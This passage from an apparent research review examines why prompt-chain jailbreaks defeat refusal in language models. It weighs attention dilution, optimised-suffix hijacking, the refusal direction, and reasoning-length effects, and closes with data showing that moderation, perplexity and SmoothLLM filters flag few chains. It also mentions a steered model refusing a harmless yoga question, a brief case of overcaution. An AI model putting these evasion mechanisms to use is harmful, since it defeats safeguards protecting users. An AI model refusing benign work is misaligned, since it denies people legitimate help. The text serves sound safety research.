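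Moving the harmful item changes more than its share of attention. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, benign items can change how the model represents the harmful item only if they come before it. Benign items on either side can draw attention from later positions away from it. If the model answers the items in order, the harmful item's position also determines how much the model has written before reaching it, which should matter if the start of the answer determines whether the model refuses.

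Saiem and colleagues also use the attention account to explain failures. One of their chains succeeded on only about a third of the requests with Llama 3, and they suggest that the harmful item may have attracted more attention there. That may be right, but without measurements of attention, the account could explain any success rate by assuming that the harmful item attracted more attention whenever the chain failed.

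## Attention measured in jailbreaks that worked and failed

Several teams have measured how much attention a model gives to a harmful request when a jailbreak succeeds and when it fails. Most found less attention on the request in the successes, as the dilution account predicts. But they measured attention at different points, averaged it in different ways and mostly did not control for prompt length, and each of these choices can produce a difference by itself. Nearly all of the measurements also come from other kinds of jailbreak, and the one comparison made within prompt chains found more attention on the request in the successes.

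### Attention while the model writes its answer

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, Du, Mo and colleagues (2025) prepared 100 five-turn dialogues that moved gradually from a benign question to a harmful one. (This is a different team from the Du and colleagues who tested the effect of context length.) They ran the dialogues on Llama-2-7B-Chat and judged the final answers by hand. The model answered the harmful question in 22 dialogues and refused in 78.

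To measure attention, they took the weight that each token of the final answer gave to each token of the dialogue. They averaged these weights over the answer's tokens and over all 1,024 heads, then added up the averages within each turn:

share of a turn = sum, over the turn's tokens, of the average weight from the answer's tokens across all heads

The harmful question in the last turn received a smaller share of attention, on average, in the 22 successes than in the 78 refusals. Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups that may differ in size and spread, gave p = 4.38 × 10⁻⁷. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 2.3 million such experiments. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, which the paper shows only in a chart.

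The first question got a very large share of the attention, the three middle questions got almost none, and the model's earlier answers got more than the middle questions did. The first question's share is probably due in part to attention sinks, since it comes at the start of the text.

This pattern may not hold for chains. By the last turn of a dialogue, the model has already answered the middle questions and has little need to attend to them again. In a chain, it still has to answer every item and has no earlier answers of its own to attend to.

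The comparison also doesn't control for length. Every dialogue had five turns, but the model's first four answers could vary in length. If the model had already refused an earlier question, its answers would probably be shorter, which would raise the last question's share of attention, and it might also be more likely to refuse again. Refusals would then correlate with high attention to the last question even if attention had no influence on them.

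Another problem is that the metric depends on the length of the final answer, because it measures attention from the answer's tokens. Each of these tokens can attend to earlier answer tokens as well as to the prompt, so a longer answer leaves less attention for the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and every token, in the prompt or the answer, has the same attention score. The prompt would get about 95% of the attention averaged over a 20-token refusal, but only about 55% averaged over a 400-token compliant answer. If a question made up a tenth of the prompt, its share would fall from 9.5% to 5.5%, even though the model processed the prompt in exactly the same way.

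Rescaling the weights so that the prompt's total is always 1 would remove this effect. Du and colleagues describe the averages in their chart as normalised but don't say how, so it's unclear whether they removed the effect.

They also compared one harmful question sent alone, which the model refused, with the same question at the end of a dialogue, where the model answered it. The share of attention on the word "heirloom" fell from 11% to 2%, and that on "heist" from 7% to 3%. But harmless words in the question lost attention too. The paper gives shares for nine words or phrases in both versions, and their total fell from 53% to 17%, about a third of its original level. "Heist" kept 43% of its original share and "rob" kept 25%, so in this example at least, the words that signal a crime didn't consistently lose more attention than the rest.

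Du and colleagues explain their results with a threshold. They suggest that safety training has taught the model to act like a classifier, giving a stock refusal once it labels a question harmful, and that the surrounding dialogue dilutes attention to the words that signal harm until the model no longer recognises the question as harmful. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is that similar models refuse in very similar words. To test it, researchers would have to look for a level of attention below which the model almost never refuses. A difference between two averages doesn't show that such a level exists.

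Pu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feint and Attack*, compared methods of jailbreaking with each other, where Du and colleagues compared individual attempts. They tested five existing methods on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. For each method, they calculated the attention on "sensitive words", for which they used verbs and nouns:

attention on sensitive words = (sum of the weights on those words over all answer steps, layers and heads) / Z

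Z adjusts for the number of steps, layers, heads and tokens, so the result is a kind of average weight. Their results were:

| Method | Attention, 7B | Success, 7B | Attention, 13B | Success, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 28% | 0.0092 | 31% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 30% | 0.0091 | 35% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 69% | 0.0085 | 63% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 71% | 0.0072 | 69% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 72% | 0.0048 | 88% |

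On both models, the less attention a method left on sensitive words, the more often it succeeded. If attention and success were unrelated, five methods would fall in this exact order only once in 120 times, so the pattern probably isn't a coincidence.

A larger fall in attention doesn't reliably mean a larger rise in success, though. On the 7B model, attention was only 2% lower for DeepInception than for TAP, but success was 39 points higher. BaitAttack had 39% less attention than DeepInception but succeeded only 3 points more often. Pu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers. With that judge, the gap in success was 5 points between TAP and DeepInception and 37 between DeepInception and BaitAttack, and on the 13B model the order of TAP and DeepInception was reversed. How closely success seems to follow attention therefore depends partly on the judge.

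Even a perfect ordering of five methods is only a correlation, and the methods' prompts differ in many ways. Prompt length, for example, could affect both the attention metric and the success rate. Attention weights across a text add up to 1, so the average weight per token is 1 divided by the number of tokens. An average of 0.0096 corresponds to a text of about 104 tokens, and 0.0053 to one of about 189. If the most successful method's prompts were about 80% longer than the least successful method's, the metric could fall by this much without the model giving sensitive words any lower priority.

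Several of the methods also reword the request, so the sensitive words may differ between methods' prompts. Because the metric covers the whole answer, it has the same weakness as Du and colleagues' metric. More successful methods get long, compliant answers more often, and those answers leave less attention for the prompt unless Pu and colleagues rescaled the weights.

### Attention before the answer, with length fixed

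Hu and colleagues avoided both problems, because they read attention before the answer begins and compared prompts of equal length. Their metric is the attention rate, which they calculate separately for each head:

attention rate = (attention share of the request inside the jailbreak) / (attention share of the request alone)

For example, if a head puts 60% of its attention on the request when the request appears alone and 30% when it appears inside the jailbreak, the head's rate is 0.5.

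One experiment added a 60-token suffix to each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and tested them on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the optimisation to about 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell on the other three models.

Before optimisation, the suffix's 60 extra tokens had already reduced attention to the request by about a fifth. Optimisation changed only which tokens were in the suffix, and attention to the request fell by more than 60% from there. The content of the surrounding text can therefore reduce attention to a request without any added length, which neither Du and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues could show.

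Most jailbreaks don't have a starting version of the same length, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreaks. They replaced a random portion of the text around the request with placeholder tokens, each the letter x. They varied the portion from all of the surrounding text to none of it, and measured the attention rate and the success rate each time.

Replacing the text, rather than deleting it, keeps the prompt the same length. Each placeholder still takes up a position and has a key that each head compares with the query at the reading position, so the sum that softmax divides by has as many terms as before. The request also stays the same distance from the start and end of the prompt. Any change in the request's share of attention must therefore come from a change in the scores. This assumes that the tokenizer doesn't merge several x's into one token.

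Hu and colleagues report that as they left more of the original text in place, the jailbreak succeeded more often and the attention rate fell. They saw this with optimised suffixes, many-shot prompts and AutoDAN, which refines a written template.

However, replacing text with x's removes not only competition for attention but also the story, examples or other content that encouraged the model to comply. Success would probably rise as that text was restored, even if attention had nothing to do with it.

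A low attention rate also has more than one possible explanation, because less attention on the request always means more attention on something else. An optimised suffix may work because the model overlooks the request, or because the model attends closely to the suffix and something in it pushes the model towards complying. The rate would fall in both cases.

The median is also limited because it counts every head equally. A head whose share of attention on the request falls from 0.2% to 0.1% has the same rate as one whose share falls from 60% to 30%. The median therefore doesn't show whether the heads that support refusal are among those whose attention to the request fell.

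These experiments also don't show whether a benign request would have lost as much attention, because Hu and colleagues used only harmful ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that it might. In that study, wrapping requests in jailbreak text lowered the attention on 13 fixed tokens outside the user's message from 0.383 to 0.225, a loss of 41%. The study's main finding is that an internal score for harmful intent can rank successful jailbreaks in the wrong order. Correcting the score for dilution didn't change that, so a large drop in attention doesn't necessarily explain what else happens in a jailbreak.

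### Attention in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so harmful words can appear in both the prompt and the reasoning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, measured the model's attention to these words in both places. They ran 100 attempts on Qwen3-8B using common jailbreaks, such as roleplay and fictional scenarios. They read the outputs themselves and judged that 42 attempts succeeded and 58 failed.

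They read attention from the tokens of the final answer, averaged over all heads, as Du and colleagues did. But they then calculated a proportion within the prompt:

attention proportion in the prompt = (attention on harmful words in the prompt) / (attention on all words in the prompt)

They calculated the same proportion within the reasoning. Dividing by the total attention on the prompt largely removes the distortion from long answers, because a longer answer takes attention from the prompt's harmful and harmless words alike. It doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's length.

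Successful attempts tended to have a lower proportion in the prompt and a higher one in the reasoning. Lin and colleagues give an example pair in which the failed attempt had 4.3% in the prompt and 0.7% in the reasoning, and the successful one had 2.7% and 6.8%. They report the same pattern on two other open reasoning models.

In the successful attempt, the model attended less to the harmful words in the prompt than in the failed one, but the proportion of attention on harmful words in its own reasoning was almost ten times as high. This complicates the idea that a jailbreak works by drawing the model's attention away from harmful content.

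Lin and colleagues argue that a model has to keep referring to the harmful words to carry out a harmful task. That seems right, but it makes the high proportion a result of complying, not a reason for it. Reasoning that works towards a harmful answer probably also contains more harmful words than reasoning that ends in a refusal. The metric adds up the attention on all of these words, so it would rise even if each word got no more attention than before.

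The low proportion in the prompt could also be a result of complying. Once the model has restated the request in its reasoning, it can take the details from there and needs the original wording less. This would help explain how a model can attend little to a request and still carry it out. It would also mean that attention during the final answer is a poor guide to why the model didn't refuse. Measuring attention at the start of the reasoning would be more useful, because the model hasn't restated anything yet.

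*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) uses prompts that contain a harmful instruction and a benign puzzle, and measures the ratio of attention on the instruction to attention on the puzzle as the model's reasoning gets longer. The ratio fell, so the instruction lost a larger fraction of its attention than the puzzle did. Length alone can't easily explain this. Both parts of the prompt stay the same as the model reasons, so if the added reasoning only diluted attention, it would reduce attention to both by the same fraction within any one head, and the ratio would stay constant.

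The refusal signal in later layers also weakened for harmful instructions as the reasoning got longer, while it changed comparatively little for harmless ones. This is a better test than comparing shares, and a prompt that pairs a harmful task with a benign one is fairly close to a chain. However, the long reasoning was about the puzzle, so it isn't surprising that the model kept attending to it. A model that doesn't reason first does nothing comparable before it starts answering a chain.

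### Attention in a prompt chain

*SeqAR* (2024), which studied prompts with a series of roleplay characters, came a little closer than *SequentialBreak* to measuring attention in a chain. It reports that the score of one sensitive word dropped significantly in a single case, but the score was gradient-based, not the attention weight itself.

Kim and colleagues measured attention in successful and failed chains while the model was generating its response to the harmful question. The harmful question got more attention in the successful chains. Kim and colleagues conclude that chains don't work by distracting the model, which seems to attend to the harmful question and still fails to refuse it.

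Both groups in the comparison are chains of the same form, which is an advantage because their lengths should differ little. But Kim and colleagues show the difference in attention only in a chart and report no test of whether it could be due to chance.

The position at which attention was measured also matters a great deal. A model needs more of a question's details to answer it than to refuse it, so attention on the harmful question should be higher in successful chains at that position, whatever happened earlier. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't overlook the harmful question when answering it, but the question may still have received too little attention just before the answer began.

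*Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024), an older paper, also suggests that high attention and compliance can occur together. It measured how much attention Llama-2-13B-Chat gave to harmful text in the user's turn and in the model's own turn. The text generally got more attention in the model's turn, whether the model refused or complied. The amount of attention on harmful text therefore can't be enough by itself to predict a refusal.

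If chains worked only because added text dilutes attention, adding more text should make them work better. Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen-3-8B by inserting irrelevant text into the chains while keeping the number of questions the same. The prompts grew from 936 to 4,000 tokens, and the success rate went from 82% to 79%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 requests.

They didn't report how far attention fell in these longer prompts. If all tokens had equal scores, the harmful question's share would drop to less than a quarter of its original value. The drop in real models may be much smaller. When Chen and colleagues lengthened texts 128-fold, attention on the harmful passage fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in six guard models. The harmful question probably still lost some attention in the padded chains, but the success rate didn't rise. The dilution account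 could still be right if the question's share was already below the threshold for refusal, or if a success rate of 82% left little room for an increase. Repeating the test with chains that usually fail would address both possibilities.

Kim and colleagues also looked for where the model stops treating the prompt as harmful. They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Llama-3.1-8B. One read the activations at the last token of the harmful question, and the other read those at the last token of the whole prompt. The training data were single requests, half of them harmful. On single requests held back from training, the probes were right 99.5% and 100% of the time, respectively.

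In chains, the probe at the harmful question gave an average harmfulness score of 0.907 out of 1. At the end of the prompt, the score depended on the number of questions:

| Questions in the chain | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score at the end of the prompt | 0.846 | 0.669 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.171 |

The model therefore still represents the question as harmful at the question's tokens, but this signal weakens by the end of the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern in roleplay jailbreaks.

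The contrast may be less striking than it looks. Benign questions that come after the harmful one can't change the activations at the harmful one, so the high score there is partly guaranteed. The probe at the end of the prompt was trained on prompts with a single request. Its low score for a prompt with nine harmless questions and one harmful one may describe the prompt as a whole fairly accurately.

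Dilution could still weaken the signal, as it could in the roleplay jailbreaks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suggests a different cause. It separates the harmful tokens' contribution to safety-related attention heads from that of the surrounding text. The harmful tokens' contribution barely differed, but the surrounding text suppressed some of the heads. If chains work the same way, the benign items weaken refusal through the information they add, even when the harmful item keeps its influence.

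Kim and colleagues' prompts also included general instructions that discouraged refusals, which could weaken the refusal signal too. If the single requests lacked such instructions, part of the large difference in success between single requests and chains may come from the instructions rather than the benign questions.

None of these studies reports the harmful item's share of attention before the answer begins, in successful and failed chains of equal length.

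## Whether lost attention causes the failure

A harmful request often gets less attention in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones, but this correlation has several possible causes. The loss of attention could stop the model from refusing. Compliance could also reduce attention to the request, because a model that writes a long answer attends partly to its own text. Or another feature of the prompt, such as a persuasive story, could both draw attention away from the request and separately make the model more likely to comply.

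Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with an intervention, in which they change one quantity inside the model as it processes a prompt and leave everything else alone. If raising the attention on the harmful item in a successful chain makes the model refuse, that chain needed low attention to succeed. If lowering the attention on a harmful request sent alone makes the model comply, low attention is enough by itself to cause the failure. Both tests need a control in which researchers make a change of the same size elsewhere in the model, because any large disturbance could alter what the model does.

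### Whether attention weights explain an output

The dispute over what attention weights can explain is older than current chat models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. The networks classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

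Neither expectation held consistently. "Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with a measure of how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The average agreement in ranking ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The paper also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network originally attended mainly to the word "waste". With the alternative weights it attended mainly to "was", and the predicted score was still 0.01, where 0 is fully negative.

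This second experiment is an intervention because it changed only the attention weights. If refusal behaves like these predictions, a harmful item could lose most of its attention without affecting whether the model refuses.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that researchers impose separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one. Some of the datasets were poor tests, because the networks hardly needed attention to do well on them. When every word in a set of news articles got the same weight, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

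They then trained whole networks to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, and succeeded, but the weights couldn't differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. To check whether the alternative weights still picked out useful words, they passed them to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, although on one of the four datasets the alternative weights worked just as well.

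Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the model computed. The dilution account has to be faithful, and even Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention weights as a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends input saliency methods instead, which aim to measure how important each input token is to a prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicts that the debate will not be resolved soon.

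The networks in this dispute were much simpler than a chat model, but one of the problems also applies to chat models. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position also contains information about other words, so attention to a position isn't simply attention to the word there. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a network where each word's vector held information about that word alone.

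In a transformer, if a benign item comes after the harmful one, the benign item's tokens can take in information about the harmful item in the early layers. A head in a later layer that attends to the benign item would then receive some of that information. The harmful item's attention share can therefore understate how much information about it reaches the start of the answer.

### Blocking attention to an optimised suffix

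Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, intervened on attention directly. They studied optimised suffixes, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The chat-template tokens sit between the user's message and the answer, and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in every layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed.

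Blocking the suffix from other parts of the text, such as the first words of the answer, only occasionally made an attack fail. This control suggests that the template tokens have a specific role, and that the attacks didn't fail merely because the intervention disturbed the model.

The suffix must do more than make the model open its answer with an affirmative phrase, because blocking still made attacks fail when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves. When they forced only the first word to be affirmative, blocking made nearly all attacks fail. When they forced a full affirmative phrase, it made more than 60% fail for most suffixes.

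They also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, but one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. They took what attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful run and copied it into the failed run, a technique called patching. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Patching the first few tokens of the answer as well made only a small difference.

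To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score:

dominance = (contribution of the part · total attention output) / (total attention output · total attention output)

Each dot denotes a dot product. A part's contribution is the sum, over all heads in the layer, of its transformed value vectors, each scaled by its attention weight. The score therefore depends on the information that attention carries as well as on the weights. The scores for the whole text add up to 1, so one part's score can rise only if the total for the other parts falls.

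Across 30 harmful requests, optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. When the attack succeeded, the request itself contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that the suffix takes over the positions from which the answer starts.

A takeover is a different mechanism from dilution, because the added text also supplies information that pushes the model towards complying.

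The blocking experiment can't fully separate these mechanisms, because removing the suffix's scores also changes the sum that softmax divides by. If the suffix had half of a head's attention, blocking it would double the weight on all the remaining tokens, including those of the request. Blocking therefore removes the suffix's information and returns attention to the request at the same time. Patching has a similar problem, because the output that Ben-Tov and colleagues copied contains the request's weakened contribution as well as the suffix's strong one.

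A defence they tested comes closer to separating the two. Of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, they shrank the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. They did this after the softmax step, so no other token's weight rose. The attack success rate on Gemma-2-2B still fell from 60.0% to 9.3%. This suggests that much of the suffix's effect comes from the information it adds. The separation isn't complete, because the model rescales its vectors afterwards, which could make the request's contribution larger relative to the rest.

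These results may not apply to chains. A search algorithm found these suffixes, while the benign items in a chain are ordinary questions that nobody has optimised to dominate the template tokens. Researchers could test this by blocking the template tokens from attending to the benign items in a successful chain and seeing whether the model refuses. They should also shrink the items' contributions after the softmax step, because blocking alone would restore the harmful item's share of attention.

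### The refusal direction

To see how a jailbreak weakens refusal, researchers need a measure of refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained one by running a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer at each position, and subtracted the averages:

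r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They calculated r for each layer and each template token after the instruction, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal in further tests. Its direction is the refusal direction. If u is r scaled to length 1, the strength of the refusal signal in an activation x is the dot product u · x. Researchers can then intervene on it in two ways:

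- Removing the direction replaces x with x − (u · x)u, at every layer and position.
- Adding the direction replaces x with x + r, at one layer and every position.

For example, if u is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the signal has strength 3, and removing the direction leaves (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues tested both changes on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

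Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent a concept such as harm or danger rather than refusal itself. This is likely enough when the calculation compares harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't.

A single direction probably doesn't contain the whole refusal signal either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for different categories, although steering the model along any of them had similar effects. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work that found families of directions that can control refusal. A weaker signal along one direction is therefore good evidence that refusal has weakened, but some of the refusal signal may remain in other directions.

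Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study an optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a very small model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised one.

They then examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the request, but with the optimised suffix present, much of their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed less to refusal. Dilution would have to produce the same pattern in a chain if some heads support refusal and others carry the request's content into the answer.

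The random suffix shows that adding a little text isn't enough, but a chain adds far more, so dilution could still matter there. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model. They also didn't restore the heads' attention to the request, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the heads contributed less to refusal because they attended less to the request or because the suffix supplied information that counteracted it.

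### The refusal signal during long reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* uses harmless puzzles to lengthen a model's reasoning. It proposes that this works through "refusal dilution", in which the harmful text contributes less to the refusal signal as the amount of harmless reasoning grows.

The main tests used Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. Removing the refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore has a strong effect on refusal in this model, so weakening it should make refusal less likely.

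The researchers placed the same puzzle before harmless, harmful and disguised harmful requests, and cut the reasoning off at six lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The signal weakened for both kinds of harmful request as the reasoning got longer. GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, showed a similar pattern.

The refusal signal changed little for harmless requests, but those requests probably had little of it to lose, so the comparison is less informative than it seems. A better control would lengthen the text with something other than puzzle reasoning, to show whether the signal weakens because the text is longer or because the model is working on another task.

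The paper also measured the falling ratio of attention between instruction and puzzle only from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. From there to 47,000 tokens, it reports the refusal signal but not the corresponding attention.

To test whether attention heads cause the effect, the researchers selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

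The paper concludes that these heads have a causal role in refusal, which seems right for the internal refusal signal. The result doesn't show that falling attention weakens the signal, because disabling a head removes everything it contributes, including any information it draws from the puzzle. A more direct test would copy these heads' outputs from a run with 1,000 tokens of reasoning into a run with 47,000. If the refusal signal recovered, the change in these heads would be at least part of the cause.

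The experiments on attention heads also measured only the refusal signal, not whether the model complied. A weaker signal may still produce a refusal, so the effect on behaviour could be small.

The evidence about behaviour comes from other models and is uneven. s1-32B, an open reasoning model, complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when it did almost no reasoning, 51% when it reasoned for its usual length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. This fits the dilution account, but the last condition changed the prompt as well as the length, so the prompt itself may explain some of the increase.

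On GPT-5-mini, the jailbreak succeeded on 36 of 50 requests (72%) at the minimal reasoning-effort setting, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high. Chance could easily produce these differences. If more reasoning steadily weakened refusal, the high setting should have had the highest success rate. However, the paper notes that the effort setting is distinct from the visible length of reasoning. The test is therefore weak evidence against dilution.

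The connection to prompt chains is also loose. On average, Kim and colleagues' chains on Llama-3.1-8B were shorter than the shortest reasoning in this experiment. A weakening that builds up over tens of thousands of tokens might be negligible at that length.

### The pull to complete every task

Chains could also work for several reasons that don't involve any loss of attention. For example, the model may comply because it has learned to do everything the user asks. This is a case of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that *Jailbroken* calls "competing objectives".

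The paper tested this idea with instructions that ruled out the usual ways of refusing, and GPT-4 complied with some harmful requests. When the researchers inverted the instructions to encourage features of a refusal, the model produced no restricted behaviour on any prompt in the dataset. Both versions surround the request with a similar amount of text, so the difference came from what the instructions told the model to do rather than from dilution by length.

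In a chain, the competing pull would be towards completing the list. If so, success should depend on how many tasks the model has to complete, not on how much text surrounds them. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text did not raise the success rate when the number of questions stayed the same.

But a chain doesn't force the model to choose between helpfulness and safety, since it can answer the benign items and decline the harmful one. The list would create a conflict only if the model's tendency to complete it were strong enough to work against omitting even one item. The general instructions against refusing in Kim and colleagues' prompts may have created that conflict instead. Repeating their test without those instructions would show how much the list contributes by itself.

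Researchers could separate this explanation from dilution by keeping all of the questions in the prompt but asking the model to answer only the harmful one, which would leave the amount of benign text unchanged. The model should go back to refusing if the pull to complete the list causes the failure, but should still comply about as often if dilution causes it. The instruction might draw attention to the harmful item, so researchers would also have to measure that item's attention share and compare prompts with similar shares.

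*Jailbroken* itself classifies long series of unrelated requests as a different kind of failure, "mismatched generalization". A model learns to handle many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to follow a series of requests without having learned to refuse a harmful one within it.

Under this explanation, safety training on chains should restore refusals even if the model's attention doesn't change. Researchers could test this by training a model to decline the harmful item in a chain and measuring the item's attention share before and after. If the model learned to refuse while the share stayed as low as before, low attention couldn't be preventing refusal. If the share rose with the training, low attention would remain a possible cause.

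### Refusals only at the start of an answer

Another possibility is that the model rarely refuses once it has started answering, so its tendency to refuse is weak by the time it reaches the harmful item.

Qi and colleagues showed how much the opening of an answer matters. The base Llama-2-7B model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell, to as little as 2.1% with the most effective phrase. With safety-trained models, they started each answer with the first tokens of a harmful one. As they supplied more of these tokens, the rate of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%.

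Refusal also depends on the text just before the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the instruction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2-7B. In a chain, these tokens come right before the answer to the first item, but they may be far from where the model responds to the harmful one. Still, the models refused most harmful requests without these tokens, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on them.

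The explanation has two weaknesses. First, Qi and colleagues took their openings from harmful answers, which should push a model towards harm more strongly than the answer to an unrelated harmless question. Second, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that for most suffixes, most attacks failed without the suffix's influence, even when the answer already began affirmatively. A chain that succeeds only because its answer doesn't begin with a refusal would be a simpler case than those attacks.

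An experiment could keep the prompt fixed and change only which item the model answers first. In one run, the model would answer the items in order. In the other, the researchers would start the answer with the harmful item's number, so that the model had to address that item first. Attention within the prompt would be identical in both runs, so if refusals were much more common in the second run, low attention at the end of the prompt couldn't explain the difference.

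The benign answers in the first run would also take some attention by the time the model reached the harmful item. This dilution during the answer could cause a difference between the runs, so the text of those answers needs a separate test.

### The example set by earlier answers

A model that has already answered several questions helpfully may continue the pattern. This resembles a many-shot prompt, except that the model writes the examples itself and they are harmless. If this is the cause, more helpful answers before the harmful item should make compliance more likely. A single sentence of any harmless text could be enough for the model to comply if the only problem is that refusals happen at the start of a response.

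Kim and colleagues' many-shot prompt never succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, while chains often did, which gives some reason to doubt that examples of compliance strongly affect this model. If they did, answers to harmful requests should work better than answers to harmless ones. But safety training may have taught the model to resist many-shot prompts in particular, and an answer the model has just written may influence it more than an invented exchange in the user's message.

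Researchers could test this by fixing the prompt and replacing the answers to the benign items before the model continues with the harmful one. They would compare three kinds of replacement text, all of the same length. The explanations predict different rates of compliance with the harmful item:

| Text before the harmful item's answer | Dilution | Refusal only at the start | Example of earlier answers |
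|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | High | High | High |
| Neutral text | High | High | Lower |
| Refusals | High | Low | Low |

Dilution predicts the same rate in every row only if the three texts take similar amounts of attention, which researchers would have to check. Two of the explanations predict that refusals lower compliance, and the row with neutral text distinguishes between them.

### A request that looks less harmful

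Putting a harmful request in a story, as in *SequentialBreak*, or rewording it, as in Tian and Tandon's combined queries, can make it look more acceptable. The model might then comply because it no longer represents the request as harmful, regardless of how much attention the request gets.

If lost attention caused the failure, the harmfulness signal should be weak at the request's own tokens. Kim and colleagues used a probe and found a strong signal there, so lost attention probably doesn't explain the failure in their plain chains. Their measurement doesn't apply to chains with a story or to reworded requests, but the same kind of probe could test those.

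A model can also recognise harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues designed a task to tell the two apart, and found that steering the model along a harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on its behaviour to steering it along a refusal direction. So a strong harmfulness signal would rule out that the request looks harmless to the model, but it wouldn't explain why the model didn't refuse.

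For chains with a story, researchers could patch the harmful request's activations by running the request alone and copying the activations at its tokens into the same request inside the chain, while holding the attention weights fixed. The weights need to stay fixed because the copied activations would also produce new keys, which would change how much attention the request gets. If the story had made the request look less harmful, the patch should restore the refusal. If too little attention had reached the request, the patch should have much less effect.

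A simpler test is to remove the benign items, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the story or the new wording works equally well without them, dilution by those items isn't needed to explain the jailbreak.

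## What input filters and guard models miss

An input filter only has to label a message, not answer it, so it could reject a chain that the chat model would follow. But it has to detect one harmful item in an otherwise harmless message. Saiem and colleagues tested a few defences on their own chains, and several other teams have measured how well guard models detect harmful text inside longer harmless text.

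### Three defences tested on chains

In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem and colleagues ran one version of each of their three narratives through three defences. The number of prompts that each defence flagged was:

| Defence | Questions and answers | Dialogue | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 2 | 3 | 19 |

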